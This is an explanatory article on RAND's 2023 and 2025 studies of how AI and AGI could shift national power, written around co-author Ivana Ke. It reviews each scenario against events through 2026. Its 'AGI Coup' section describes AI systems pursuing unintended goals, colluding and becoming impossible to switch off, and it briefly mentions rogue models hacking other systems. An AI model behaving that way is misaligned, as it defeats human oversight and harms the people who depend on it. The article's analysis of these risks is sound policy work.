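# Ivana Ke and RAND's scenarios for artificial general intelligence and national power

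## Who is Ivana Ke, and what has she published on AI?

Ivana Ke is a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organization, and the second-named author of two publications on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the power of nations. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) is a short paper in a RAND series of perspectives on timely policy issues. It describes four near-term futures that differ in who controls AI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) is a full research report that extends the exercise to eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The team carried out 26 interviews for the report.

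Ke co-wrote both the 2023 paper and the 2025 report with Barry Pavel, Gregory Smith and Lea Sabbag. Michael Spirtas, James Ryseff, Keller Scholl and Domenique Lumpkin also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, Ashwin Acharya and Yusuf Mahmood also co-wrote the 2025 report. Pavel is the first author of both. By 2025 he was a vice president of RAND and the director of its National Security Research Division, with more than thirty years in the field. Neither publication identifies who wrote which passage, so the views in each belong to the team, and Ke's own opinion on the questions they raise is unknown.

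### Her record at RAND

Ke's career is known only from two short author notes. The one in the 2025 report describes her as a research assistant interested in defense innovation, AI and force development (how a military decides what forces to build), with a regional focus on China and Taiwan. It says she has researched Chinese domestic politics, China's economy, People's Liberation Army doctrine and Chinese influence abroad, and holds a bachelor's degree in government and politics. A note from spring 2024 gives her title as "Research Assistant–Chinese Language Specialist" in RAND's Washington office. No RAND profile page for her has turned up, nor has any work under her name alone.

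The 2024 note comes from a conference paper on military budgets, *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution in Comparative Organizations* (Young, McKernan and colleagues, 2024). Ke is one of its ten authors. A commission set up by the US Congress to review how the Department of Defense plans and spends had asked RAND to study sixteen other organizations for comparison, and this paper covers China and Russia. Young, McKernan and colleagues found that leaders in both countries set priorities from the top but have trouble carrying them out, and that both systems are weak at preventing graft and controlling quality. China's leaders in particular give military modernization steady support over long periods. The same ten people wrote the book-length version, *Volume 1, Case Studies of China and Russia* (2024). Ke is also one of 23 authors of Young, Heath and colleagues' *Executive Summary*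 (2024), which condenses nine case studies from three companion volumes. None of this work concerns AI, though it fits the interest in the Chinese military that both author notes mention.

She also had a small part in another RAND project on the future of AI. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) thank Ke and two others for taking notes at a workshop in Washington on June 12, 2024. Twelve participants, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, received two descriptions of a flourishing world in 2045 and worked backward to the steps that might have led there, a technique called backcasting. Case studies of earlier technologies, such as electricity, were meant to keep the speculation realistic. The organizers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios. Ke and her co-authors took nearly the opposite approach in their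 2025 report on artificial general intelligence, looking for the outcomes with the largest consequences even where the odds were low.

### RAND and the terms its authors use

RAND grew out of Project RAND, a partnership between the Douglas Aircraft Company and the US Air Force, and became an independent nonprofit in May 1948, according to Wikipedia's article *RAND Corporation*. It is based in Santa Monica, California. Government agencies, international organizations and foundations sponsor most of its work, and donors support some of the rest. An undated *RAND Corporation* profile on a job board lists about 1,770 staff and $346 million in annual revenue. The 2025 report came from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. Gifts and RAND's own operating income paid for the report, and two outside reviewers, Dwight Phillips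 and Shaun Ee, peer-reviewed the draft. RAND has since continued to work on the subject. In *Infinite Potential*, Sytsma (2026) drew lessons from 26 games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI.

Several technical terms recur in this literature. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms humans in every field, a step beyond AGI. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. Compute is the chips and data centers that developers need to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, so a developer can lose an expensive lead through a single theft or give it away by publishing the file. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here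 mainly advanced chips. Governments that want to slow a rival's AI program tend to start with chips because they are physical goods that only a few companies make and customs officers can stop.

In a footnote, the 2025 team acknowledges that researchers have offered several definitions of AGI, and explains that it is interested in what very capable AI would do to world politics, whatever the label. That is reasonable for the team's purpose, but it leaves open how a reader would know that AGI had arrived.

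### Four futures in the 2023 paper

Pavel and colleagues wrote the earlier paper in a year when the public had just gained access to much more capable AI and the debate was mostly about jobs, inequality and human extinction. They thought this debate had neglected geopolitics. They drafted several scenarios, each with a different actor in control of AI development, and asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to critique them. They did not report how many experts they consulted, who these people were or what questions they answered, so readers cannot check the paper's claims of consensus among them.

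The first scenario, "U.S. Companies Lead the Way", closely resembles 2023. The federal government leaves the technology largely unregulated, private firms direct almost all the research money, and engineers keep moving to Silicon Valley. Officials understand AI less well than the people who build it, and the government plans to buy useful inventions once they exist. Companies keep collecting consumers' data, and social media remain full of disinformation.

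In "U.S. Government Takeover", the government seizes control because it fears a catastrophe, possibly acting with close allies such as the United Kingdom. It uses nationalization and regulation to gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centers, advanced algorithms and skilled people. The authors compare this with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. They expect other governments to respond with their own programs, which could start an arms race. They also expect countries that lack the means to take part to suffer economically.

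The "Chinese Surprise" scenario resembles the Sputnik launch. Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that nobody abroad expected, because policymakers in the advanced democracies had spent years playing down Chinese progress. The breakthrough depends on a combination of heavy state funding, data from a huge population, and military-civil fusion, a policy that lets companies, universities and the armed forces share computing infrastructure. American leaders then worry that China has gained a military edge they cannot match.

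In the last scenario, "Great Power Public-Private Consortium", governments, companies, universities and civil society groups pool money and computing resources across borders. They build common tests of the reliability of AI systems, and international bodies set standards for responsible use. Growth and safety advance together. This is by far the most optimistic of the four scenarios and the least explained, because the authors do not say what would persuade rival powers to share a technology that sets them against each other in two of the other scenarios.

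Some human institution stays in charge in all four. Yet the paper's boldest finding is that AI might stop being a tool of states and companies and become a geopolitical actor itself, with motives and objectives unlike theirs. The paper bases this on the fact that people do not understand how AI systems reach their results and cannot foresee the indirect effects of the instructions they give them. Both are fair reasons to worry about control, but they don't show that a system would form its own aims and act on them in world politics, and the paper doesn't explain how that would happen. The team took up this gap in 2025, when it devoted one of its eight scenarios to AGI systems seizing power.

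Multinational firms have long competed with governments, but the authors argue that large technology companies reach further into daily life because they track people's locations and habits and shape what information they see. AI firms also have access to enormous investment and computing power.

The authors also expect advanced AI to spread as computing power grows and openly available software improves, allowing more people to build powerful applications for both admirable and terrible ends. They predict a mixture of enlightenment and chaos in which humanity muddles through, as it has with earlier technologies. They expect regulators to stay behind because governments move slowly, cannot match private salaries and have not settled whether or how to regulate AI. They think international control will be even harder because AI lacks the chokepoints that make it possible to restrict nuclear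 weapons. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own takeover scenario, in which Washington monopolizes compute, since compute would then be a chokepoint. Their advice follows the more pessimistic view of control and puts resilience to harm ahead of attempts to deny others the technology.

### Was the forecast about China right?

According to the paper, experts in 2023 agreed that China was "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance in AI, and they credited the United States with a superior ability to empower private innovators. But China might do better than the United States at integrating existing AI into its workplaces and weapons, because Chinese organizations have a record of refining technology that others invented and the Communist Party favors uses that extend across society. The experts' confidence reads a little oddly after "Chinese Surprise", where foreigners show similar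 confidence before the shock, a resemblance the authors do not mention.

The experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed for the 2025 report gave China more credit. They generally agreed that the United States led, and nearly all placed China second. They expected China to remain a serious competitor because of its deep pool of AI developers, its several large technology companies and its state support. In the heading for this finding, Pavel and colleagues call China the "pacing threat" in AI, a phrase close to "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for the rival against which it measures its own forces. The interviewees had mixed views on what Washington could do to widen its lead.

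An expert could hold both opinions at once, since a country may rank second in a field for years without producing a breakthrough. The interview script in the 2025 report contains no question specifically about China, so the country's ranking must have come up in discussion of other topics. Because the experts are anonymous in both publications, readers cannot tell whether the same people had changed their minds or the team had found different people. The safest reading is that by 2025 the team's sources were talking more about China's strengths and less about its limits.

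The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the best models were still American. In the Chinese version on the news site Huxiu, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they write that the United States has the most advanced chips and models but an aging power grid, while China has plenty of electricity and a strong manufacturing base but lacks leading-edge chips.

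So the 2023 experts have been right that the United States would lead China. The paper does not define a major new advance, so it is unclear whether they were also right that China would produce none. A Chinese model that nearly matched the best American models with much less compute might qualify for some readers and not for others. Their explanation now looks weaker. If a shortage of chips is what holds China back, the American lead comes partly from control of hardware as well as from private enterprise, and AI has at least one of the chokepoints that the 2023 paper said it lacked.

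The remark about integration now looks like the more useful part of the forecast. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. In the podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Neither source shows which country is ahead in using AI. But if Mallaby is right, an American lead in breakthroughs, the point on which the 2023 experts were most confident, could matter less than the Chinese talent for adoption, which the paper treated as a lesser advantage.

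## How does the 2025 report build its scenarios?

For the 2025 report, Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and asked what the transformation might look like. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 experts about the drafts, and revised the scenarios into the final eight.

The 2025 report spends little time defending the premise. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047. A later RAND review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the survey's answers depended on the question. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Other forecasts are much earlier. By early 2026 the median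 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2033, though its test for AGI is easier to meet than many definitions. So the possibility of AGI is a reasonable starting point. The assumption that it would be transformative is more contestable, because some economic skeptics accept that AGI may come soon but expect regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organizations to delay its effects until the 2040s or later.

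### The drafts and the interviews

The team first searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". They thought the field had too little theory, so they also read statements by companies, independent journalists and technologists. However, companies that sell AI have reasons to describe it as world-changing. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem in forecasting, where the boldest predictions often come from the firms that invest the most.

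The first drafts grouped possible futures by whether people manage to govern AGI. In "New Renaissance", they keep it under strict controls and it speeds up science. In "The Corked Bottle", they halt its development because the risks look too great. The other three drafts describe failures of governance. In one, AGI systems dominate and humans have no clear role. In another, a single country or alliance seizes AGI and leaves everyone else behind. In the last, nonstate actors use it to create a "neomedieval" world of weak states and constant threats. The interview script introduced four outcomes but listed these five, an error that probably did no harm.

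The team sought interviews with prominent commentators, especially people who had written about AI, technology and geopolitics together. Each interview was to last about an hour. The interviewers promised confidentiality and said they would destroy their notes after publication. They asked whether humanity was on a path to AGI, which outcome was most likely, which was preferable, and what other scenarios policymakers should consider. Two further questions concerned a future in which private firms lead while the government struggles to keep up, and another in which Washington nationalizes computing resources. Both futures resemble ones in the 2023 paper.

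Pavel and colleagues don't report how many experts gave each answer. They write that "some", "many" or "virtually all" experts held a view, so a reader cannot tell an even split from a lopsided one. They also don't say which draft the experts considered most likely, although the script included that question.

Almost all the interviewees feared that society would not be resilient enough to cope with even an aligned AGI. They expected large productivity gains along with serious disruption, and thought existing regulations and international bodies were poorly suited to AGI. They also agreed that governing it would require very different approaches from those governments had used for earlier technologies, though some proposed CERN and the governance of nuclear weapons, both decades old, as models.

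The interviewees disagreed about who should take part. Some wanted a "CERN for AI", a single multilateral body that would develop AGI, named after the European Organization for Nuclear Research, where many countries do physics together. Others doubted that this could succeed and wanted the United States to keep a permanent lead with a group of trusted partners. Several interviewees favored partnerships between governments and AI companies, but there was a similar disagreement about which countries to include. Such a partnership might include America's rivals, but some experts thought the United States would benefit more from a smaller one with only its allies. The interviewees thought joint development was unlikely to work without trust between Washington and Beijing.

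The interviews changed how the team organized its scenarios. Experts often brought up centralization, and many thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern than one with many, where untrustworthy actors could get hold of them. The team therefore made the number of developers the main variable in the final set, replacing the success of governance. Two of the interview questions were about who controls AI, which had encouraged this focus a little. Among the draft scenarios, "The Corked Bottle" kept its name, while "New Renaissance" has no obvious successor. The draft about nonstate actors resembles "The Wild Frontier", and the draft about a single dominant power became two scenarios, one led by the United States and one by China.

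### Assumption-based planning

For the scenarios' underlying assumptions, the team drew on assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explain that military planners had usually extrapolated from current trends to a single most likely future. That is reasonable in a stable world, but in uncertain times no single future is very likely. Their method begins instead with the assumptions behind an organization's current plans, and has five steps:

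1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Find the ones that plausible events could overturn within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption hold or, if its failure would be welcome, help it fail.
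5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case an assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's later book with the same main title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. It also assumes a free table, so reserving one by phone is a shaping action. If the car has been unreliable, repairing it is also a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action.

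Pavel and colleagues used the method loosely. It is mainly a tool for improving existing plans, and Dewar and colleagues recommend taking an assumption from the plan, supposing that it has failed, and imagining a fictitious but plausible world around that failure. The 2025 team had no plan to test, so it wrote the fictitious worlds and set out the assumptions behind each one. The first scenario, in which a coalition of democracies leads, is the closest thing to a plan. The team uses it as a baseline because many policymakers hope for it, and some later scenarios reverse one of its assumptions, such as that developers can keep AGI under control.

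Dewar argues that scenarios built from a plan's broken assumptions are automatically relevant to the organization that made the plan, whereas planners often struggle to connect outside consultants' scenarios to their own decisions. The 2025 scenarios are closer to the consultants' kind because they address American policymakers in general rather than a particular agency's plan.

The team also wanted to identify signposts, but the finished scenarios list assumptions without them. Stopping early has a good precedent. Dewar and colleagues found that even partial use of the method helped people think differently about uncertainty, and the 2025 team had a similar aim. But policymakers who want to know which of the eight futures is approaching have to work out the warning signs themselves.

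### Why choose improbable futures?

The team chose scenarios for the size of their effects, including tail risks, which are unlikely events with extreme consequences. They reason that even a small chance of a massive loss can justify preparation. For instance, a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 lives has an expected toll of 100, twice that of a 50 percent chance of losing 100 lives. The team also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning, from the foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Dewar uses Pearl Harbor too, describing officers in 1940 who dismiss the suggestion of a Japanese air attack on Hawaii.

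The 2025 report links its choice to RAND's work on deep uncertainty, which RAND defines as situations where people do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities relate. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that decisionmakers then need more than prediction-based analysis. Its alternative, robust decision making, combines assumption-based planning with scenarios and computer modeling. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how analysts use this method to test strategies against a huge number of plausible futures.

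For this framework, the 2025 team cites an online guide in which RAND explains the approach to water planners, who can model how a water system would perform under many assumptions about supply, demand and regulation. Nobody has a comparable model of world politics after AGI, and the 2025 team did not test any strategies. It adopted the approach's reason for looking beyond the most likely future, but not the calculations that would let a planner compare responses.

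Deep uncertainty also weakens the argument from expected losses, because that argument needs a probability, such as 1 percent, that nobody can supply. Sarma and colleagues caution that people can use catastrophic tail risks to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, and that this spending takes resources from present problems. They prefer measures that would be worthwhile in many futures. Extreme scenarios can help planners find such measures, and Sarma and colleagues note that preparing for hard cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

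### Two levels of centralization and four end states

The final framework has two axes. The first is centralization, which ranges from a single actor or small coalition to many developers, though the table shows only two levels. The second axis has four geopolitical end states, three of which compare a country's relative power with its position before AGI. In the fourth, development stops before AGI arrives.

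| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely (decentralized)** | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 2. Cold War 2 | 3. The Wild Frontier | 4. The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads (centralized)** | 5. The New '90s | 6. Authoritarian Advantage | 7. The AGI Coup | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing |

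High costs favor a small number of developers, because few organizations can afford the necessary compute. A technical breakthrough that lowers those costs lets more organizations take part. Export controls on chips, or rules about who may develop AI, also keep the number small. Sharing through a formal coalition concentrates development, while open collaboration spreads it. The owners of a finished model can also spread development by releasing the weights for anyone to download. Pavel and colleagues chose this axis partly because governments can influence it. Their interviewees also mentioned public funding, which a government can give to a few developers or to many.

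The authors considered a fifth end state, in which the United States and its adversaries gain on the rest of the world in equal proportion, but folded it into the first two because such gains tend to favor one side. This keeps the table simple, but Cold War 2 fits awkwardly. It ends in rough parity between the United States and China, and belongs in the second column only because China has caught up. A fifth column would also have drawn attention to countries outside the rivalry, which could lose ground whichever power came out ahead.

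The axes are also not independent, as the 2025 report acknowledges. The number of developers affects which countries gain power, but political decisions before and during development also affect the number of developers. The eight cells are therefore not necessarily equally likely.

### An example: export controls and cheap training

The two axes can interact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training an AGI takes 100,000 advanced chips, and that developers in both the United States and China have that many. The race is close, so the world is in the upper row of the table. The United States and its allies then tighten export controls until no Chinese developer can assemble more than 10,000 chips. If the American government and its companies work together, one actor now leads, and the world has moved to the lower row, perhaps toward The New '90s. A political decision has changed the degree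 of centralization, and it may also have made war more likely, since in Mushroom Cloud Computing the loss of access to chips helps push China toward force.

Researchers then publish a method that cuts the number of chips needed for an AGI to 5,000. The export controls still limit every Chinese developer to 10,000, but that is now twice the requirement. Companies and governments elsewhere may have enough chips as well. The world returns to the upper row, where the result could resemble Cold War 2 if only a few actors own 5,000 chips, or The Wild Frontier if hundreds do.

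In this simple model, an actor can develop AGI if it has at least as much compute as training requires. Export controls reduce the compute of some actors, while a breakthrough reduces the amount that every actor needs. An actor that steals the weights does not need to train a model.

American developers would still have an advantage, because they could use the new method on 100,000 chips and perhaps build a much better system. How much that would matter depends on whether a country close behind the leader can get most of the benefits, a question Pavel and colleagues leave open.

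### What can these scenarios support?

The report states that its scenarios are not predictions and do not cover every possible future, and that some of its assumptions may prove false. Because most of the interviewees were AI experts, the scenarios may give technical matters too much weight and reproduce the experts' blind spots. Finding interviewees among people who write publicly about AGI and geopolitics may have added another bias, since such people are likely to think the connection between the two is important.

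The 2025 report discusses the spread of AI through an economy in several scenarios, but neither of its axes measures it, which may be a gap. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favored the countries that built the institutions to use a new technology widely, even when others had invented it. If AGI follows that pattern, the number of developers may matter less than the report suggests.

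The main argument of the review by Sarma and colleagues supports the 2025 team's approach. They argue that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, so planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios. Planners should then prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, as defense planners do for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. One limitation of the review is that language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers had to remove errors that included references to papers that did not exist.

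Sarma and colleagues also describe a dispute about detailed scenarios. Supporters say that critics of a concrete story have to identify the step they find implausible. Skeptics reply that a series of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. The AGI Coup, for example, rests on four main assumptions. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. Policymakers can therefore use the 2025 scenarios to see what to think about, but not to rank the eight futures by likelihood.

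Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners who want to act on scenarios set concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan. Their examples include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. These triggers are signposts, though the researchers don't call them that. They warn against tying automatic responses to the triggers, since AI has already passed striking thresholds without a dramatic change in policy. For the 2025 framework, a useful signpost would be the amount of compute needed to match the best existing models. A sharp fall would be a sign that development was about to spread to many more actors, even if every export control was still working.

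## What happens in the eight scenarios, and do they hold up?

Each scenario in the report pairs a short story about the future with a discussion of the assumptions behind it. Pavel and colleagues published the scenarios in mid-2025, so readers can now compare some of those assumptions with the events of late 2026.

### Four futures with many developers

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States still gains the most, because its companies, universities and armed forces adopt the technology quickly while Washington and its allies deny chips and data to China and Russia. Attack and defense stay in balance, so AGI does not upset the military order. The authors compare this scenario to the internet, which the United States developed and spread first among its allies.

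This scenario depends on American research staying ahead and on AGI earning enough money for private firms to keep investing. It also depends on allies cooperating on chip controls, since the United States does not control the supply chain alone, and on developers keeping AGI reliable. Ke and coauthors say they are unsure whether a technical lead would bring geopolitical advantage at all.

The American lead has held so far. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used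 Nvidia chip. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

Denial through export controls, however, has limited the chips China owns more than the chips it can use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at about one million H100-equivalents this year. All the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March come to roughly 690,000 on Cottier and Bye's figures.

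Cold War 2 has fewer developers because AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China therefore crowd out everyone else and end up with roughly equivalent systems. Each tries to deny the other research and resources and to lock other countries into its own AGI. Both deploy autonomous drones, ships and submarines during their disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a miscalculation could start a war. The paper's main analogy is the arms race with the Soviet Union. Another is biotechnology, where weak international coordination has held back common safety standards.

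Parity in hardware looks distant. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The contest for users abroad is easier to recognize. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the model's weights, which Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains could let Moonshot reach far more users than it could serve with its own chips.

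Publishing weights also moves the world toward The Wild Frontier, in which governments lose control of both the inputs to AGI and the finished models. Corporations, criminals, political radicals and hostile states use AGI for their own ends. Some train superintelligent systems with few precautions, and malfunctions damage critical infrastructure. The United States faces many disruptions at once, though no single attacker defeats it, and states in general lose power. The authors compare this world to cyber operations, in which many small actors can do harm, and to American fears in the 1960s that many other countries would follow China in building nuclear weapons. Those fears proved exaggerated, so the second analogy is also a reason to doubt the scenario.

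The scenario depends on AGI being cheap and easy to develop. So far powerful models have been expensive to create but cheap to copy, and copying may be enough for the scenario to hold. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of December 3. Washington considered banning open weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A government that later bans them cannot recall the files already released, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce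 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets inspectors monitor data centers. The United States and China sign it but evade it. This scenario requires a warning early enough to act on, and AGI must still be so demanding to develop that an agreement among a few countries can stop most of the work. The scenario is modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Washington and Moscow kept developing weapons while those treaties were in force.

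Pavel and colleagues call the result a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In an invented example, each country scores 3 if both comply and 2 if both cheat, while a lone cheater scores 4 and its rival 1, so cheating always gains a point. But if expected accidents from each secret program lower both countries' scores by more than a point, a country does worse by cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The leaders in The Corked Bottle also fear accidents, but evidently not enough to give up the advantage.

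There have been warnings but no treaty, only talks between the United States and China. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, mentions numerous recent incidents in which rogue models hacked other systems, and describes two bills in Congress as early attempts at safeguards. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for more discussions.

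### Four futures with one leader

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. The technology favors attackers, since it finds security flaws more easily than it fixes them, so Washington decides to control development directly and keep AGI from spreading. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind, and the United States decides who shares in the benefits. For this to happen, the country must depend much less on its allies than it does in the coalition scenario, and AGI must leave the government's legitimacy intact. The authors concede that their analogies here, America's position after the Cold War and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, are weaker.

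Washington did take more control in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. By mid-October the administration had not published its rules, and outsiders could not tell which models the rules covered or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

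This is control over release, whereas in the scenario the government directs development. It was not a close partnership either. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, according to the Center for American Progress. But the June directive treated British users the same as Chinese users, which is closer to The New '90s than to the transatlantic market in the coalition story.

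The assumption about attackers also has some support. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. This supports the premise of The New '90s but makes its plot less plausible, because a government cannot contain a dangerous capability by controlling American companies if anyone can download it elsewhere. The American lead is also shorter than the story requires. It has averaged seven months since 2023, though it reached 14 at its widest.

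In Authoritarian Advantage, China comes out ahead instead of America. AGI suits centralized regimes, which can use it to watch their citizens, repress dissidents precisely and manage the disruption from automation. China leads in putting AGI to work across its society and wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared compute. America suffers disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and its protectionist response slows growth and strains alliances. The authors recall that many Western thinkers once wrongly feared Soviet central planning would outperform markets, but they argue that AGI could solve problems the Soviet planners could not, such as the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell an autocrat only what the autocrat wants to hear.

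For now, China has little compute to share. It rents foreign chips on a large scale, and its leading developer had to turn customers away, so it is poorly placed to supply three continents. The scenario's emphasis on adoption is more plausible than its account of China sharing compute, and it matches the Chinese talent for integrating technology that the 2023 paper identified.

In The AGI Coup, companies use AGI to speed up AI research and soon have superhuman systems. Cautious firms and states fall behind, and armed forces come to rely on the technology for critical tasks. The systems pursue goals nobody intended, coordinate with one another, and become so essential that people cannot switch them off even when they see the problem. The authors compare this to a military coup but warn that human examples are a limited guide.

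Their evidence gets weaker as the scenario proceeds. To support the assumption that AI can pursue unwanted goals, they cite experiments in which systems learned unintended goals. To explain why oversight fails, they cite automation bias, people's tendency to defer to an imperfect machine, especially when decisions are fast or hard to check. They have only early research on collusion between AI systems, and they assume much more collusion than anyone has shown. They don't try to explain how the systems would overthrow governments.

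The experiments on unintended goals also bear on the assumption about safeguards. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which the RAND authors cite, Shah, Varma and colleagues argue that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its specification is correct. A system could therefore behave well in its developers' tests and badly in a situation they had not foreseen, though this would fall far short of a coordinated seizure of power.

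In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees the American lead in AI growing while export controls cut it off from the chips it needs. Its leaders expect permanent weakness and consider radical action, perhaps against Taiwan, where one company dominates the production of advanced chips. The paper mainly compares this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic sanctions. It also cites two attempts to stop rivals from obtaining dangerous technology: the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iranian nuclear facilities. It acknowledges that China, unlike prewar Japan, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy.

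The scenario depends less on what AGI can do than on what Chinese leaders believe it can do. Iraq is a better example of this than the paper suggests, because the invaders found no active program to build weapons of mass destruction. The scenario also depends on chip controls working. China does face a chip shortage, but its access to foreign clouds makes its position less desperate than Japan's. If Washington cut off that access, the two cases would be more alike. Specialists still debate the timing of the danger. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), for which RAND helped commission the papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed of the race.

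### Do the stories match their labels?

Several of the scenarios don't hold up against the 2025 report's own text. Cold War 2 is the mildest case. China gains by drawing level with the United States, but in the report's full description of the scenario's end state, AGI empowers adversaries "over the United States", which doesn't happen here.

The Corked Bottle has a larger problem: its story doesn't fit the authors' definition of a halt. They define a halt as AGI development stopping before AGI arrives, with no impact on geopolitics. In the story, both powers continue to fund powerful AGI programs in secret, explore military uses and watch each other for violations, and the world remains highly unstable. Elsewhere the authors describe this end state as "halted or significantly delayed", and delay is the better description. The difference matters because a policymaker might want a verified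 halt but fear a slow, secret race.

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, development does not stop at all. As written, the scenario is about the risk of war during a race. The table labels this future "War", but the story goes no further than China threatening force over Taiwan. A war might destroy the island's chip factories and leave both sides without the hardware for AGI, but the story does not describe that step or explain why the survivors would not rebuild and resume.

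Two of the scenarios are also in tension. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI solves the dictator's dilemma because it is "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", but in The AGI Coup it is neither. Different scenarios can rest on different assumptions, and the authors intended some to reverse others. But they treat controllable AGI as a significant and disputed assumption in the coalition scenario, and take it for granted when the owner is a dictator. The experiments they cite on unintended goals are just as relevant to Chinese systems. If alignment is hard, an autocrat who replaces flattering officials with an AGI adviser may be trusting a machine that has its own goals.

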